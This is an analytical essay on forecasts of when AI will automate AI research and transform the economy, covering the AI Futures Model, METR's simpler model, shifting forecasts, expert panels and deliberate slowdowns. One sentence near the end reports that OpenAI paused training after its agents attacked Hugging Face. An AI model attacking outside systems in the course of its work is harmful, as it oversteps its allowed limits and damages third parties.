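Even AI that could do everything would take time to change the economy. Chan and colleagues accept that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation all take time. AI could design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to make it, transport it and give it to each patient.

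Lee gives the example of Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years before the debate, he thought they would soon be everywhere. They already worked well and needed no major breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits slowed their spread. For humanoid robots, he expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or more affordable machines.

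Simple arithmetic gives a similar range. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double production every year, they will have made 100 million after about 14 years. If production quadruples every year, this takes about eight years. Automated research could shorten the wait by making robots easier to make, but companies would still have to build the factories.

Cotra thinks software holds humanoid robots back more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once, and the profits would pay for more robots. Lee replies that the bodies are also inadequate, particularly the hands, and that a robot isn't worth buying if it needs repairs every week.

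People could also do the physical work while AI supplies the expertise. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost. A novice guided this way might do much of an experienced electrician's work. Some of the economic effects would then come sooner, but the work would still require permits, materials and willing workers.

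### Might AI research be slower to take off than other work?

Despite its title, *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* doesn't contradict premise 1, because it is about how suddenly each field will be automated, not which field comes first. Progress in automating AI research looks steady because companies work on it constantly, whereas neglected fields such as teaching and fiction change abruptly once companies turn to them. The essay predicts a year or two in which public models do much worse at tasks unrelated to AI research than they could if companies put more effort into those tasks.

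This supports premise 5 if the neglected skills need only some extra training, because an automated laboratory could work on thousands of them at once. But the essay also predicts that the remaining skills will be more specialised and less related to each other, so training a model in one may not help much with the next. The laboratory would then need separate data for each, and the fields with the slowest feedback would still come last.

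### The choice of end point

Premise 5 is unnecessary for someone who only wants to forecast superhuman AI research, because a laboratory could reach that point with models that know little about law and can't control a robot.

AI that can do all desk work is harder to build, since it requires either skills that transfer or methods that learn efficiently. It doesn't need robots, and most of the relevant material is already digital, though much of it is private. Progress could be fast once research is automated, but benchmark scores would be poor evidence that AI could do all desk work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption may explain some of that gap, but the test also leaves out parts of people's jobs.

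Transforming the economy requires much more. Suppose desk work makes up half of all the work needed to produce the economy's output, and AI does it instantly and for free. By Amdahl's law, output can at most double, even if everyone who had a desk job moves to physical work. One doubling within a few years would be extraordinary, but the industrial revolution eventually multiplied output many times. To match that, AI would probably also have to speed up physical work or invent products that need much less of it.

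Self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand its own industrial base without people, is further off still. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years below 10%. Yet Cotra recalls Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intellectual abilities within ten years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to build, repair and deploy machines.

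## When do forecasters expect AI to take over AI research?

Forecasters have few trends for predicting when AI will become self-sufficient, but several for predicting when it will automate AI research. AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts of this automation. In November 2026, the group concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, up to three years earlier than it had expected in August.

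### From time horizons to a date

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a company that develops a superhuman coder in 2027. The forecast behind that milestone relied largely on METR's time horizons and worked in three steps.

1. Estimate how quickly the horizon doubles, and extend the trend.
2. Decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, allowing for the fact that METR's tasks are tidier than real ones.
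3. Bring the date forward, because AI will speed up research along the way.

Suppose the coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take a 500-fold increase, or nine doublings. The coder would then arrive in early 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in 2030 if each takes five and a half. Step 3 would make both dates earlier.

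Step 2 is mostly guesswork, but a bad guess has a limited effect on the forecast. If the coder needs a horizon of three years instead of one, the forecast lengthens by fewer than two doublings, or about six months.

The shape of the trend matters more. The forecasters thought each doubling might take less time than the one before, since a system that can manage a one-year project may already have most of the skills for a two-year project. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, nine doublings take about two years instead of three, and even an endless series would take only 40 months.

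Critics objected that the starting point hardly affects the date on such a curve. A model with a one-hour horizon is two doublings behind a model with a four-hour horizon, but on this curve it would reach a one-year horizon only three months later. Some also thought the forecast would persuade only people who already shared its assumptions. Lifland disagreed with much of the criticism, but accepted some of it and agreed to change the write-up.

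The 2025 model gave December 2028 as the arrival date for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes that nobody had noticed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which predicts when an automated coder will arrive. The group defines that arrival as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

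The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding. This speeds up software research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The forecasters originally used the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

That choice made the model's forecasts sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. In an analysis METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In the earlier example, nine doublings take about two years if each is 10% quicker than the last, and four and a half years if each is 10% slower. The full model probably gives a wider range of dates because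 it also assumes that compute grows more slowly after 2030, which makes late doublings take even longer.

The forecasters largely accepted this weakness. They say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the compute needed for an automated coder, and now give most weight to how much AI uplifts a company's software engineers.

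An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

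Different inputs change this date by much less than 21 years. If uplift was 1.2 in August, the date becomes spring 2029. If the excess doubles every three and a half months, it becomes late 2027. This faster rate is based on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. It is adjusted because Claude Mythos was unusually far above the trend.

Staff probably overestimate their uplift from AI, but the forecasters point out that this affects the doubling time only if the overestimate is growing. It may well be growing, because the gap between time saved and value gained tends to widen as AI improves.

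Their other new method extrapolates from revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn and see when the trend reaches that amount. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him roughly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three himself, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

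### METR's simpler model

Kwa built a model with eight parameters instead of 33, and it doesn't use time horizons at all. In it, S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The first term applies Amdahl's law, assuming AI's share of the work takes no time. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β again sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it.

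Kwa's inputs are educated guesses. He assumes AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032.

A rough calculation that leaves out any speed-up from AI gives a date close to Kwa's median. Suppose AI could do 40% of the work in January 2026, and effective compute has to grow 20-fold to raise AI's share from 50% to 73%. On Kwa's curve, getting from 40% to 99% then takes a roughly three-million-fold increase. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, and if it kept that pace, the increase would take just under six years, until late 2031. Kwa's date therefore seems to depend mainly on current trends continuing, with the speed-up from AI roughly offset by slower growth in compute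 and discoveries getting harder.

The two inputs that delay the date most are faster diminishing returns and slower gains in automation as models improve. Kwa found that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if both were unfavourable. He suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

Several of his assumptions are deliberately cautious. For instance, AI never automates everything, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the rest. But the model leaves out advanced research taste. If choosing research programmes is much harder to automate than the rest of the job, AI could do 99% of the tasks and still not be a superhuman AI researcher.

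### How AI Futures Project's dates have moved

*AI 2027* explains in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year, and that their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and that his co-authors expected later dates.

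The median forecasts moved even later during 2025. The Guardian reported this under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction", and AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
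|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder should arrive before a superhuman AI researcher, so the table understates how much the forecasts moved between April and August.

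AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons for the April change. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the nine-doublings example, these two changes remove about 22 months, slightly more than the year and a half his median moved.

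### The November forecast

The next change was mainly due to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reproduces a chart of their forecasts that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Those dates are for the broader milestone, not for an automated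 coder or a superhuman AI researcher.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
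| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods rely heavily on the same data from Anthropic, and in particular on METR's estimate. METR thought this estimate could be much too high or much too low.

The last method discards every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 doesn't match METR's figure. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the simulations had a speed-up that large. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few that remain may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they hadn't worked out why so few of their simulations had such a large speed-up in November.

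Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but two weeks later he argued that forecasters were overreacting. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that experiment compute explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR allowed. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute for experiments. Using Greenblatt's model, he calculates that if experiment compute grew twice as fast as usual, progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in AI's help.

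He also doubts that Anthropic's researchers gain as much from AI as they report. If AI made each of them seven times as fast, he calculates, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, which would make progress about 1.1 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model, so this comparison leaves out what AI had contributed by then.

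His other objection is that METR's assessment of how fast AI research is going doesn't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly reach the broader milestone of being superhuman at everything else. The assessment therefore gives people who doubt premise 5 no reason to change their minds about it, even if they now expect automated AI research sooner.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His view seems to fit the evidence better than a confident forecast of 2027, because so much of the recent change comes from one company's single uncertain estimate.

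### Company targets and expert panels

Other forecasts refer to different events, and some of them aren't really forecasts.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, by OpenAI's own standard | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | Median of 2032 |
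| Forecasting Research Institute's panels, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The date in OpenAI's September *Research acceleration* is a target. A company may set an ambitious target to motivate its staff or attract investors, and OpenAI will itself decide whether it has met this one. Anthropic has similarly predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but says that a more precise definition of the milestone and predictions about the steps leading up to it would have been better. The post considers the prediction unlikely to come true.

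Clark's probabilities, which The Decoder reported in May, are proper forecasts. His milestone is stricter than AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher because it requires that no humans be involved. A company could do better with only AI researchers than with only human ones and still benefit from keeping some people. Six months before METR published its assessment, Clark nevertheless gave his milestone better than even odds of being reached by the end of 2028.

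The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median answer was 2050, assuming that this happens before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance, so their answers imply only about half that, or 40%, by 2050.

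Part of the gap between these dates and 2027 comes from comparing two different milestones, automating AI research and matching professionals at everything from law to teaching. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050 if they thought the missing capabilities would be slow to follow.

But definitions explain only a small part of the gap between the panels and AI Futures Project, whose broader milestone is similar to theirs. That milestone requires AI to match top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which is in some ways harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional. AI Futures Project still expects it by 2028, about two decades before the panels do. So the two groups must disagree about how fast AI will improve, and probably about premises 4 and 5.

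The panels also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. In a separate 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect earlier dates than the panels gave, though not necessarily 20 years earlier, because benchmark scores can rise much faster than the ability to do whole jobs.

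### How accurate have the forecasters been?

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing its predicted pace of progress on various measures with the actual pace. If the scenario reaches a milestone in 24 months and actual progress is 75% as fast, the milestone takes 32 months. The group estimated the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted pace in April 2026 and at 70–90% in August. Kokotajlo calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace.

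These grades depend on which measures go into the average. Steve Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, pointed out that the 65% reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction more than AI's effects in the real world. Uplift, which matters most to the argument, was at only 17% of the predicted level. A reply from the *AI 2027* side noted that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is a good sign that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show how much AI helps researchers.

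The August grade also left out some of the older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The group admits that several predictions were wrong. For example, China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed.

In November the authors calculated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than a year before, another estimate had put it far behind schedule, so the effect is probably hard to measure. Progress may have sped up a great deal in between, but the earlier estimates may also have been too low or METR's too high.

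Naam thinks the forecasters are still far too optimistic because they extrapolate from benchmark tasks. On real work at an 80% success rate, he puts the time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and nine minutes for Google's. By his comparison, the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high. He accepts that *AI 2027* expected a gap between benchmarks and real work. A constant hundredfold gap would set the forecast back by only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. A widening gap would be more serious. Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasters' curve did, and if that continues, the gap will keep widening.

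According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. That forecast was too low if METR's central estimate of a doubling is right. METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. However, METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, it contributed a factor of about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range.

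An older forecast went wrong in the same direction. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. The models were nearly right about spending and the price of computing power, but they relied on an estimate that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the estimated rate gives a fourfold gain, while the real one gives more than 200-fold. Most of the estimate came from a single paper about one image-recognition task. The November forecast also depends on a single study, though it could be wrong in either direction.

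### What if companies slow down on purpose?

Nearly all the early dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. AI Futures Project's documents used to imply that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, its forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown is easy to misread. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance for 2027 is then only 36%, even though the forecaster could accurately say that, without a slowdown, one will "probably" arrive that year.

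This mattered less when companies never paused development. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press. These pauses were short, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks could have a larger effect if such delays became routine. If a new generation of models normally takes six months, delaying each one by six weeks would make a year of progress take about 15 months.

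Longer slowdowns are possible. Way Into AI reports that California's governor has proposed an emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on self-improving AI. Zvi's *AI #197* describes a second essay by Dario Amodei on what legislation to pace AI development should include. OpenAI has suggested a way to track the progress of its base models (models that have only been through pretraining). Such tracking could help companies or governments limit the pace.

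The forecasts may make a slowdown more likely. After giving their November dates, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If governments or companies take that advice and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.
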